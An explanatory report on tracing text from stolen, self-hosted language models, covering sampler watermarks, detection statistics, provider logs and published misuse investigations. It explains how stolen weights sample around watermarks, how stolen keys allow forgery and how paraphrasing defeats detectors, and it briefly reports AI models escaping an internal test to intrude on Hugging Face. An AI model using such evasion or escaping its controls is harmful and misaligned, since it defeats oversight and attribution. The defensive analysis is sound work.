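# Watermarks, logs and fingerprints after a language model is stolen and self-hosted

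## How a language model produces text and what a thief takes

Attributing AI-generated text means establishing whether a language model wrote it, which model, and who was using that model at the time. A company that offers a language model as an online service can often do this for its own output. Its software makes the final choice of each word and can hide a statistical pattern in those choices, and its records link each answer to an account.

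Both abilities depend on the company running the model itself. The model's weights, billions of learned numbers, are stored in a set of files. A 2024 report on protecting weights by RAND, an American research institute, described them as "the learnable parameters that encode the core capabilities" of a model. Anyone who copies those files can run the model on other machines. Running a model on machines the user controls, or self-hosting, is routine and lawful for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Self-hosting a closed model takes a theft or a leak, and the developer can then no longer see what the copy writes.

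### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer asks a hosted service to write a short appeal for donations after a flood. A typical service goes through roughly the steps below, though many send out the text while the model is still producing it.

| Step | What happens | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | The service checks the customer's login or key, payment status and usage limits | Provider's software |
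| Prompt | The service adds its own standing instructions to the request and cuts the whole into tokens | Provider's software, with a vocabulary file that usually travels with the weights |
| Computation | The machines run the tokens through the weights | Weights file, plus code to run it |
| Next-token probabilities | The computation yields a probability for every token that could come next | Follows from the weights |
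| Sampler | A piece of code picks one token, and the computation starts again with that token added | Provider's software |
| Output filter | A separate program checks the text for forbidden content | Provider's software |
| Log entry | The service records some or all of the prompt, answer, account, time and network address | Provider's software |
| Delivery | The service sends the text, sometimes with a label or signed metadata | Provider's software |

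A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Models work from a fixed vocabulary of them; Meta's first LLaMA model had 32,000. For each token *i* in the vocabulary the weights produce a score, *z_i*, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The model computes the scores from its weights and the prompt. Whoever runs the model can set the temperature, *T*, and a lower value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens.

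Suppose the appeal so far reads "Please give" and only three tokens can come next: "generously" with a score of 2, "today" with 1 and "now" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the first to 87%. The sampler then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, a number below 0.67 gives "generously", one from 0.67 to 0.91 gives "today", and a higher one gives "now". A draw of 0.71 therefore produces "Please give today", and the machines compute new probabilities for the next token.

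A provider can watermark its text at this point by deriving the draw from a secret key instead of leaving it to chance. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text works this way. The stolen files do not contain the watermark, so the thief has nothing to remove and can use any freely available sampler to produce text without it.

The same goes for the filters and the log. Safety behaviour, however, is partly in the weights, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. A stolen copy starts out with that training intact, but it may not last, since the thief can train the model further. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, notes that users can sometimes strip the guardrails from downloadable models, which are the same kind of file that a thief has.

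To run a stolen model, a thief needs the weights, the vocabulary file and code that matches the model's design. That code is freely available for common designs, but if a closed model has an unusual design, the thief would have to steal the code too or reconstruct it, partly from the names and shapes of the arrays in the weight files.

### Entropy, p-values and error rates

Much of the evidence about tracing is statistical, and a few terms recur. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. In bits, it is

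H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

Four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 2 bits. If one token has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits. Such low entropy is common. For example, after "The capital of France is", a competent model gives nearly all the probability to one token. A watermark hidden in the choice of tokens depends on having more than one plausible token, so it builds up quickly in a loosely worded essay and slowly in a legal formula or routine code.

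A p-value is the probability of seeing evidence at least as strong as the evidence found, if there were in fact no mark. For example, a detector might have a secret list of words, chosen so that each word of an unmarked text has an even chance of being on it. If 65 words of a 100-word text are on the list, the p-value is about 0.0018, the chance of getting 65 or more heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin. People often confuse the p-value with the probability that the text is unmarked, which also depends on how common marked texts were to begin with.

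Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They first decide what share of unmarked texts the detector may wrongly flag, then measure what share of marked texts it catches at that setting. For example, a detector that wrongly flags 10 out of 1,000 unmarked texts and catches 900 out of 1,000 marked ones has a true-positive rate of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

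A detector that finds 90% of marked messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others would be respectable in a laboratory but poor in many investigations. If 100 of 100,000 messages came from a stolen model that leaves a mark, the detector would find 90 of them but also flag 999 of the other 99,900, so only about one flag in twelve would be right. Searching a large platform for a rare source requires a false-positive rate far below 1%, and a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate.

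### Stolen weights and distilled models

A rival can acquire much of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to an existing model, collects the answers and trains a new model on them. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, traced the technique to work by Google researchers in 2015 on image and speech recognition, and said it is now commonly used to make synthetic training data. In the 2015 version, the new model learned from the old one's full set of probabilities. A customer of a hosted service mostly sees only the finished text, which the provider's sampler has picked using the model's probabilities.

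In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these firms had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, using millions of requests. The requests went through the American companies' own interfaces, through cloud providers, and through resellers whose systems automatically obscure data about the user. The firms also used a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" to get round regional restrictions, and switched automatically to another route when a provider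 blocked one.

The official advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But both came out after mid-2025, and DeepSeek had released the first version of R1 in January 2025. Later updates to the DeepSeek models may explain part of the mismatch. The general accusation does not depend on the list, but the list is weak evidence of which models were used to train R1 and which were used to train V3.

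All of those requests passed through a service that somebody else ran, which matters for tracing and is what the agencies' recommendations rely on. They advise providers to look for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, compare usage with subscriptions, alter the answers they send to suspected distillers, and pool their findings with cloud platforms and resellers. These measures don't work against a stolen copy, because it sends the developer no requests.

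A stolen copy has the original weights, so it gives the same probabilities for the same prompt, apart from small numerical differences between machines. A distilled model has new weights and resembles its source only as far as it has learned to imitate it. Public language tends to blur this distinction. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) describes a bill against distillation, titled the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April 2026.

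Thieves can also steal access to a model without taking its weights or creating a new model. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes "LLMJacking", in which criminals hijack a company's paid access to a hosted model and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. The provider's sampler and logs keep working during such a theft, but the account in the log belongs to the victim.

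### Known leaks and thefts

The best-known leak of model weights involved LLaMA, which Meta announced in February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Meta gave the files to researchers who applied for them. About a week after the announcement, somebody posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another. At two bytes per weight, the largest version takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Meta had already published the code for running the model, so outsiders needed only the files. Within days, a volunteer programmer released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

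LLaMA leaked through people to whom Meta had given access. The leak of a Mistral model in early 2024 also began with authorised access, at a customer. Neither developer could recall the leaked files.

The closest recent case to a theft by intruders is at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers and suffered two breaches in October 2026. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. The Chinese-language *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that they reached unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. Those weights may well run if they were versions saved partway through training, but they may be useless if they were fragments of files.

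In July 2026 intruders also entered Hugging Face, a site where people download open-weight models. Perrigo reports that the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's most advanced weights. One could have happened without becoming public, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and a developer that does notice has reasons to keep quiet. With no confirmed case to study, the evidence on tracing stolen models comes largely from experiments in which researchers act as the thief, using open-weight models.

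### Four questions for an investigator

An investigator who has a suspicious text, such as the flood appeal with a fraudster's bank details at the bottom, may want to know four separate things.

The broadest question is whether AI wrote the text at all. Knowing that it did rules out few suspects, because more than a billion people use such systems and many honest charities draft their appeals with them.

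A planted mark or a pattern of wording specific to one model may identify which model produced a text. But neither distinguishes a stolen copy from other copies of that model, including the one the developer runs for paying customers.

It is harder to establish whether the text came from a copy outside the provider's control. The original and the stolen copy produce the same probabilities, so an investigator can't tell them apart from the text alone unless the official service adds something that the copy lacks. The investigator has to show that the text bears the marks of this model but did not come from the provider's service, either because it lacks the watermark that the service adds to all its output or because the provider has searched its logs and found no record of it. This argument can fail if editing destroyed the watermark or if the logs are empty. 杨 reports that Fireworks, for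 example, keeps no prompts or answers from its hosted models by default.

The last question is who was responsible, which is usually what the police or a platform cares about most. With a hosted service, investigators can at least start from an account, even if the name on it is false or the account was hijacked. A stolen weights file holds no record of who is running it. A mark unique to one copy could at best show whose copy leaked. In LLaMA's case, that would have pointed to one of the researchers on Meta's list, but anyone with the torrent already had the files.

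## Watermarks added while the text is sampled

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark at least some of the text their hosted models write. The sampler adds the watermark using a secret key. Readers can't see it, but a detector with the key can measure it in a long enough passage.

Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, divide such a watermark into three parts:

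- The seed generator combines the key with the last few tokens to make a number, the seed, for each step.
- The sampling rule uses the seed to pick the next token from the model's probabilities.
- The scoring function recomputes the seeds for a finished text and measures how closely the tokens follow them.

A hash function computes each seed from the key and the few tokens before it. The function always gives the same number for the same input, but its results look random to anyone without the key. A detector with the key can therefore recompute the seeds from the text without running the model. It can also work on an excerpt, because each seed depends on only a few tokens of the text.

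### Green lists

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposes a scheme in which the software hashes the previous token at each step and uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. In the strict version, the sampler picks only green tokens. This makes a very strong mark but ruins some sentences, because "Obama" may be on the red list after "Barack". The softer version adds a constant, δ, to the score of every green token before the scores become probabilities.

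In the flood appeal, the tokens that could follow "Please give" were "generously", "today" and "now", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that only "today" is on the green list and δ is 2. The score of "today" rises to 3, and its probability rises from 24% to 71%. After a different word, the lists would change and "today" might be red. The boost matters much less when the model is nearly certain. If a red token has a probability of 97% and a green token has 1%, adding 2 to the green token's score raises its probability only to about 7%.

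To detect the mark, the software rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, and *G* of the text's *T* tokens are green, the test statistic (unrelated to the token scores *z_i*) is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. With a 25% green list, 200 tokens of unmarked text would contain about 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A marked text with 100 green tokens has a z of 8.2, which unmarked text would reach less than once in a trillion tries. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at 4, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. In this example, 75 green tokens would be enough to exceed it.

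"A Watermark for Large Language Models" tested the scheme on about 500 texts of 200 tokens from OPT-1.3B, a small open-weight model, with half the vocabulary green and δ set to 2. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, compared with 100 expected by chance, and the detector caught 98.4% of them. Most of the texts it missed had low entropy, typically because the model was reciting something a person had written. The detector missed none of the three-quarters of texts with the highest entropy.

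Repetition can also make the detector flag human text as watermarked. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", the detector will count fifty green tokens in a human-written biography that uses the full name fifty times. Counting each distinct pair of tokens only once prevents this.

### Gumbel sampling

Green lists change the model's probabilities, at some cost in quality. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a rule that keeps the probabilities and changes only the source of the randomness. The key and the preceding tokens give every token *i* in the vocabulary a number, *u_i*, between 0 and 1. The sampler then picks the token with the largest value of

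u_i^(1/p_i)

where *p_i* is the token's probability. The exponent handicaps unlikely tokens by just enough that, over all possible keys, each token wins as often as the model's probabilities say it should.

Suppose the tokens "generously", "today" and "now" have probabilities (*p*) of 67%, 24% and 9%, and receive the numbers (*u*) 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3. Raising each *u* to the power 1/*p* gives about 0.36, 0.64 and almost 0, so the sampler picks "today", which has the largest result. The detector adds up −ln(1 − *u*) for the tokens in the text, and "today" contributes 2.3. Unmarked text averages 1 per token, while marked text averages more because the sampler favours large values of *u*.

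The drawback is that the key and the preceding tokens fully determine which token is chosen. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike under a fixed key, even though each answer on its own is statistically normal. Much recent work on watermarks is about restoring the lost variety.

### SynthID-Text

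SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, also uses the key as a source of randomness but picks the winner through a knockout tournament. For each new token, the software goes through these steps:

1. It hashes the last four tokens together with the key to get the seed.
2. From the seed it computes *m* scores for every token in the vocabulary. Each score is 0 or 1, with equal probability.
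3. It draws 2^m candidates using the model's probabilities, so a likely token usually enters several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first score goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. The next round uses the second score, and so on until one candidate is left.

A tournament with three rounds needs eight candidates. Suppose that the same three words come up again later in the flood appeal, and that the draw produces "generously" five times, "today" twice and "now" once. The seed gives them these scores:

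| Token | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| generously | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| today | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| now | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the first round, two copies of "generously" are paired, so one advances. The other three copies lose, two to "today" and one to "now". In the second round, "generously" beats "now", and the two remaining copies of "today" are paired, so one advances. In the final, "today" beats "generously" 1 to 0.

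Over all possible draws and pairings, these scores raise the probability of "today" from 24% to about 40%. A different set of four preceding tokens would give different scores, which might lower the probability instead. Averaged over all seeds, these effects cancel out as long as each match has exactly two competitors. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a version with more competitors per match, which leaves a stronger watermark but makes the text worse.

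The method generally uses 30 rounds, which would require drawing more than a billion candidates for every token. The software can instead apply the equivalent change directly to the probabilities. It also omits the watermark when the same four tokens recur within an answer, because repeating the same bias could trap the model in a loop.

The simplest detector takes the mean of all the scores:

Score = (1 / mT) Σ_t Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(x_t, r_t)

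Here *g_ℓ* is the score in round *ℓ*, *x_t* is the token at position *t* and *r_t* is its seed. In the example, "today" scored 1, 0 and 1, a mean of two-thirds. One token is too little evidence, but 200 tokens and 30 rounds yield 6,000 scores. Unmarked text should average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.0065 if the scores are independent, so an average of 0.53 would be strong evidence of the mark. Google's researchers also built a detector that learns from marked and unmarked examples and performs better than this simple average.

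### How reliable the marks are

Google tested how watermarking affects quality in its live Gemini service by sending a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Dathathri and colleagues, who published the results in *Nature*, compared users' ratings of about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side and found no significant difference either. Watermarking increased the time per token on Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model, from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%.

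The live test was very large, but Google ran it itself and published only totals, and a thumbs-up is a crude measure of quality. Still, the result makes it plausible that a provider can watermark nearly all of its model's output without annoying customers.

Detection is less dependable. It improves with the length and entropy of the text. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, which leaves less room for the watermark. Watermarks in code are especially hard to detect. When Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, it detected marked code little better than chance. The watermark also lowered one model's correctness by three points.

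Editing also weakens the mark. OpenAI uses its own scheme, textGrain. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the textGrain detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words. Detection also varies by language. In a test on prompts in all 24 official EU languages, OpenAI detected 69.0% of the Spanish texts but only 42.2% of the Romanian ones at the same false-positive rate, though a stronger setting improved detection in the languages with lower rates.

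The advertised false-positive rates may also be too optimistic. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* that many schemes guarantee a 1% rate only as an average over all possible keys, while a provider normally uses a single key. If nine keys in ten gave no false positives and the tenth gave a rate of 10%, the average would be 1%, but a provider using the tenth key would wrongly flag ten times as many human-written texts as promised. They tested 1,000 keys on a reconstruction of OpenAI's detector and found an average rate close to 1%, with rates well above that for some keys.

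The learned SynthID-Text detector sets its threshold using a sample of unmarked text, and that threshold can be wrong for other kinds of writing. On Python code, the detector missed the 1% target with every key that Dao and colleagues tried.

One recommendation for schemes whose guarantee holds only on average across keys is to require much stronger evidence. A provider that wants an actual false-positive rate of 1% could flag only texts with a p-value below 0.000025, which would protect against most unlucky keys but miss more marked texts. That correction doesn't work for the learned SynthID-Text detector. An investigator who relied on a false match would search the provider's service for a text that came from somewhere else.

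### Who watermarks text in late 2026

A theft can deprive investigators of a watermark only if the provider was already using one. Public documents confirm that three large providers use text watermarks, and these providers expanded that use in the second half of 2026 as EU marking rules took effect.

| Provider | Scheme | Marked text | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini app since 2024; Gemini API, AI Studio and Antigravity, start dates unknown | No public tool for text from hosted models |
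| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | All 19 models on its list, worldwide | Approved organisations, such as regulators, police and researchers |
| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT in the EU; API worldwide if the customer turns it on | Approved research institutions |

Google's use of the mark in the Gemini app is well documented. The evidence that Google also marks text from its API, which other companies' software uses to access the models, is a thread on its developer forum, *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*. A reply there said that API text had no watermark, but a correction in August 2026 said that it did, as did text from AI Studio and the coding tool Antigravity. Google's forum staff were asked when this began but gave no dates for individual models.

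Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced the change in August. Bergmann's *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 already carried the mark by mid-September. Older models followed during the autumn. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists text watermarks for all 19 models, and for nearly all of them on partners' clouds too. The mark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a customer changes the temperature or related sampling settings. The date of a Claude text therefore matters, since the same model may have written unmarked text in September and marked text in November.

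OpenAI's coverage is narrower, since ChatGPT users outside the EU and API customers who leave the option off get unmarked text. Its scheme prepares several adjusted versions of the model's probabilities, each favouring different tokens, which average to the original probabilities. The key selects a version, and the sampler then makes a fresh random choice from it. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes this as combining the green-list and Gumbel approaches, with a limit on how much of the model's entropy the mark may use. OpenAI says it wanted more control over the trade-off between detection and variety. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarks and their detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

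Meta's researchers have published two watermarking schemes. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) restores variety to Gumbel sampling by switching between two keys. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) replaces the switching with a method that detects 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers at the same level of variety. Neither paper establishes that Meta's products use the schemes. Bergmann lists Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere among about 190 signatories of the EU's code of practice on marking, but a signature doesn't prove that a company's text already carries a watermark.

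Outsiders can't easily check the providers' claims. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find Claude's watermark without the key, using a published test that looks for a consistent bias in how a model chooses between four words after different strings of digits. The test worked on a small open-weight model that Desyatirikov had watermarked with SynthID-Text. On Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked, it found no watermark in any of ten set-ups.

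Desyatirikov showed on the open-weight model that a small programming choice could explain such a failure. If the software counts the prompt as text it has already seen, it switches off the mark where the test looks for it. In a redesigned test, Fable's choices shifted a lot, while those of two sibling models that Anthropic had not yet marked barely shifted. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than others, so the planned analysis was inconclusive. An unmarked open-weight model also showed a shift of about the same size. Anthropic later marked the sibling models, and one of them developed a similar shift without refusing any requests. This result is better evidence for Anthropic's account, but it is much weaker than a check with the key would be.

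### What disappears with the sampler

Suppose a thief runs the stolen weights with an ordinary sampler and uses them to generate another 200-token flood appeal. The detector can still rebuild the green lists, but the thief's sampler never used them, so each token has about a one-in-four chance of being green. The text will have about 50 green tokens and a z near 0. About 95% of such texts would have between 38 and 62 green tokens, well short of the 75 needed to reach the detection threshold.

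| Scheme | Measure | Provider's marked text | Stolen weights, ordinary sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (25%, 200 tokens) | Green tokens | 100 in the example, z = 8.2 | About 50, z near 0 |
| Gumbel sampling | Average of −ln(1 − u) | Above 1 | About 1 |
| SynthID-Text | Mean of the 0-or-1 scores | Above 0.5 | About 0.5 |

A thief can avoid this kind of watermark without changing the model's weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) explains why for models that anyone can download. The provider uses a key to modify the model's probabilities before sampling, but anyone with the weights can sample from the original probabilities instead.

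The *SynthID* watermark is separate from the model's weights. According to Google's developer documentation, adding it to an open-weight model takes no training, only a configuration that the developer passes to the text-generating software. Writing about open models, Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that "enforcing watermarking on these models deployed in a decentralized manner is difficult". The same difficulty applies to a closed model whose weights have leaked.

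Anthropic's technical explanation says that its watermark changes only the source of the randomness used to pick words, which puts it in the sampler. The company's help page describes the watermark as applied "at the model level", but in context this means that the mark appears whichever Claude product a customer uses. A provider could instead train a similar pattern into the weights, but none of the three providers says it has done so.

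A missing watermark is stronger evidence of a stolen copy when the detector rarely misses the provider's own text. If a provider marks everything and uses a detector like OpenAI's, with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, the detector will find no mark in 20% of the provider's 200-token passages and 99% of the thief's. A negative result is then about five times as likely if the thief wrote the text. After somebody changes a quarter of the words, the detector misses 83% of the provider's passages and the ratio falls to about 1.2, so a missing mark is almost useless as evidence. If the provider marks only some of its text, as OpenAI does, a missing mark is weak evidence even for an unedited passage.

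### If the thief also takes the key

The serving software needs the watermark key for every token, so an intruder with enough access to that software could copy the key along with the weights. The thief could then forge the provider's watermark, and the stolen key wouldn't help investigators find the thief.

A thief who has the key can forge the watermark by running the same sampling rule with the same key and settings, and the detector will report a match. Google tells developers in its documentation to keep the configuration private because otherwise the watermark "may be trivially replicable by others". Forgery is much harder without the key. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) tried to imitate the watermark by studying watermarked answers, and only about 4% to 15% of their attempts succeeded.

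A forger who has the watermark key doesn't need the stolen weights. Google's documentation notes that models with the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, can share a watermark, so the forger could put the mark on text from another model with that tokenizer. After a key theft, a match no longer proves that the text came from the provider's service, or even from its model.

Gloaguen and colleagues warn that forged watermarks damage a provider's credibility, because people can falsely attribute harmful text to it. Genuine matches also become weaker evidence, since anyone confronted with one can blame a forger. The provider can switch to a new key without retraining the model, but it must keep the old one to check older texts. If a text with the old watermark mentions events that happened after the switch, the official service probably didn't write it. Without such a clue,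 the text could be an answer from before the switch or a later forgery.

Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could also identify customers by giving each one a different key and checking which key matches a suspicious text, and that outsiders couldn't tell whether it was doing so. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that can identify a user or an organisation. Customer keys wouldn't expose a thief who used none of them, and a thief who stole a customer's key could make that customer look responsible. The provider would then need its own records to show that the customer had never received the text.

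## Provider logs, labels and signed metadata

Those records can be detailed. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI collects ChatGPT users' names, contact details, dates of birth, payment information, prompts and uploaded files. It also receives the network (IP) address, device, browser, date and time of each request. Since July 2026, Anthropic has reserved the right to ask consumers to confirm their age or identity, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

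Investigators can use these details to trace the user through other companies. An internet service provider may know which subscriber had an IP address at a given time, and a bank knows who holds a card. This can lead to the wrong person if the user used a VPN, which replaces the user's IP address with its own, or paid with a stolen card.

### How long the records last

Providers usually keep a consumer's chats until the user deletes them. When someone deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, though it may keep banned content or accounts longer. Anthropic keeps consumers' chats for five years if the users allow it to train on them.

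Businesses mostly use the models through an API, where providers keep records for less time. OpenAI logs API use to monitor abuse, and these logs may contain prompts and answers. Google's *Additional usage policies* allow authorised employees to read Gemini API content that the company's filters flag. Google Cloud sells the same models to larger customers and generally logs prompts only when Google's classifiers find something suspicious. Anthropic lists its retention periods for business customers on a help page, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*.

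| Service | Ordinary prompts and answers | Flagged material | Who can be exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Customers OpenAI approves |
| Google: Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period published | Projects Google approves |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Not logged for abuse monitoring | Prompts for up to 90 days | Customers with a master agreement |
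| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | 2 years, and 7 years for classifier scores | Customers Anthropic approves, with limits for its strongest models |

Anthropic describes retention differently in its developer documentation, *API and data retention*, where it states that it does not retain prompts and answers by default, except for its strongest models. Both descriptions can be true if 30 days is an upper limit, but an outsider can't tell how long Anthropic keeps an ordinary Claude answer.

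Providers keep much less data on customers with a "zero data retention" agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic don't store these customers' prompts or answers after responding. For approved Gemini API projects, Google also removes IP addresses and account identifiers before logging. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, and it may hold flagged prompts and answers for up to two years.

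In 2026 the providers and their largest customers argued over these exemptions. From 9 June Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, including for customers who previously had none. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works.

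OpenAI took the opposite approach in August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its new system automatically looks for patterns across requests, while the content stays on the customer's machines or under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic has since announced a similar option in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The monitoring data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account, and warnings go to the customer's staff.

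These arrangements protect confidential work, but if the flood appeal came from such a customer's account, the provider might have no copy of it. An investigator would then have to ask the customer for one, and the customer may be the suspect.

### What account data has revealed

About 70 websites posing as local newsrooms, all registered within ten weeks in mid-2025, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic linked them to one Claude account and to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The account's prompts all specified the same format, with exact character limits and three or four internal links per article, and the sites ran on shared infrastructure behind a single deployment.

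Anthropic banned the account and the agency and gave other companies a list of sites and social media accounts. The account data identified only the contractor. Anthropic couldn't confirm which clients had paid for the work and found no evidence that a government had directed it.

*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar investigation. A group of ChatGPT users was promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. They wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They used VPNs because OpenAI blocks access from Russia. One of them also generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of the channels' activity.

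OpenAI banned the accounts and concluded that they very likely originated in Russia. The language of the prompts is good evidence about who typed them but weak evidence about who was paying, and OpenAI did not name a state agency. It also could not determine how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute.

Most of this operation did not involve ChatGPT. OpenAI found that its models had not written the articles on the institute's website, and that 34 of a sample of 36 had been copied from elsewhere online. The operators exposed the whole project by using ChatGPT, a hosted service, for the social media posts and logos. Someone running a stolen model could make the same mistake by using ChatGPT for a minor task.

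Anthropic had more evidence when it attributed three accounts to Iranian state propaganda institutions. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users had registered through VPNs with foreign phone numbers. But in their conversations with Claude they repeatedly named their locations, employers and roles, and some of the documents they produced carried an institution's official footer. Anthropic checked these details against public sources, and in one case against technical data from the account. It then banned all three accounts and shared its findings with other companies and researchers.

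Users also paste in material they wrote elsewhere. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert influence operations. The reports gave OpenAI evidence of a far larger campaign than the one the user had asked ChatGPT to help plan.

The account may belong to a victim, as in LLMJacking. Criminals whom Anthropic links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole API keys from companies they had broken into, then used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic banned accounts and contacted victims and the authorities. In 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners.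 The provider's records identify whose key the intruder used, and investigators then need the prompts, times and IP addresses to separate the intruder's requests from the owner's.

Companies solved all of these cases and chose to publish them, but withheld most of the underlying account data. The cases show that logs can identify a careful operator, but we can't estimate from them how often investigations fail.

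None of this evidence reaches the provider when somebody runs stolen weights. The thief's software may log requests, but investigators would have to find and seize the machine to read the logs.

### Searching stored answers for a match

A provider that keeps its answers can also check a suspicious text by searching the stored answers for the most similar one. It reports a match if the similarity is high enough. The answers need no watermark, and the method can still work after heavy editing because it compares whole passages.

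Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*. They first built DIPPER, a model with 11 billion weights that rewrites whole paragraphs. Paraphrasing with DIPPER cut the detection rate of DetectGPT, a detector that doesn't rely on a watermark, from 70.3% to 4.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

They then stored 15 million generated texts and searched them for the originals of the rewritten ones. One search method counted shared words, giving more weight to rare ones. The other converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so texts with few words in common could still match. Searching detected 80% to 97% of the rewritten texts, depending on the setting, while wrongly flagging 1% of human-written ones.

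The result was impressive in 2023, but the database was small for a commercial service. OpenAI told the news site Axios in July 2025 that ChatGPT was receiving more than 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that rate, the database's 15 million answers would cover about nine minutes of use. A larger database contains more accidental near-matches, so the provider must require closer matches to keep false positives down, and therefore misses more of the rewritten texts.

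A match can also wrongly suggest that the model wrote the text. If a charity worker writes an appeal and asks a model to correct the spelling, the stored answer will be almost identical to the worker's draft. The search would correctly find that the text had passed through the service, even though the model had only corrected the spelling.

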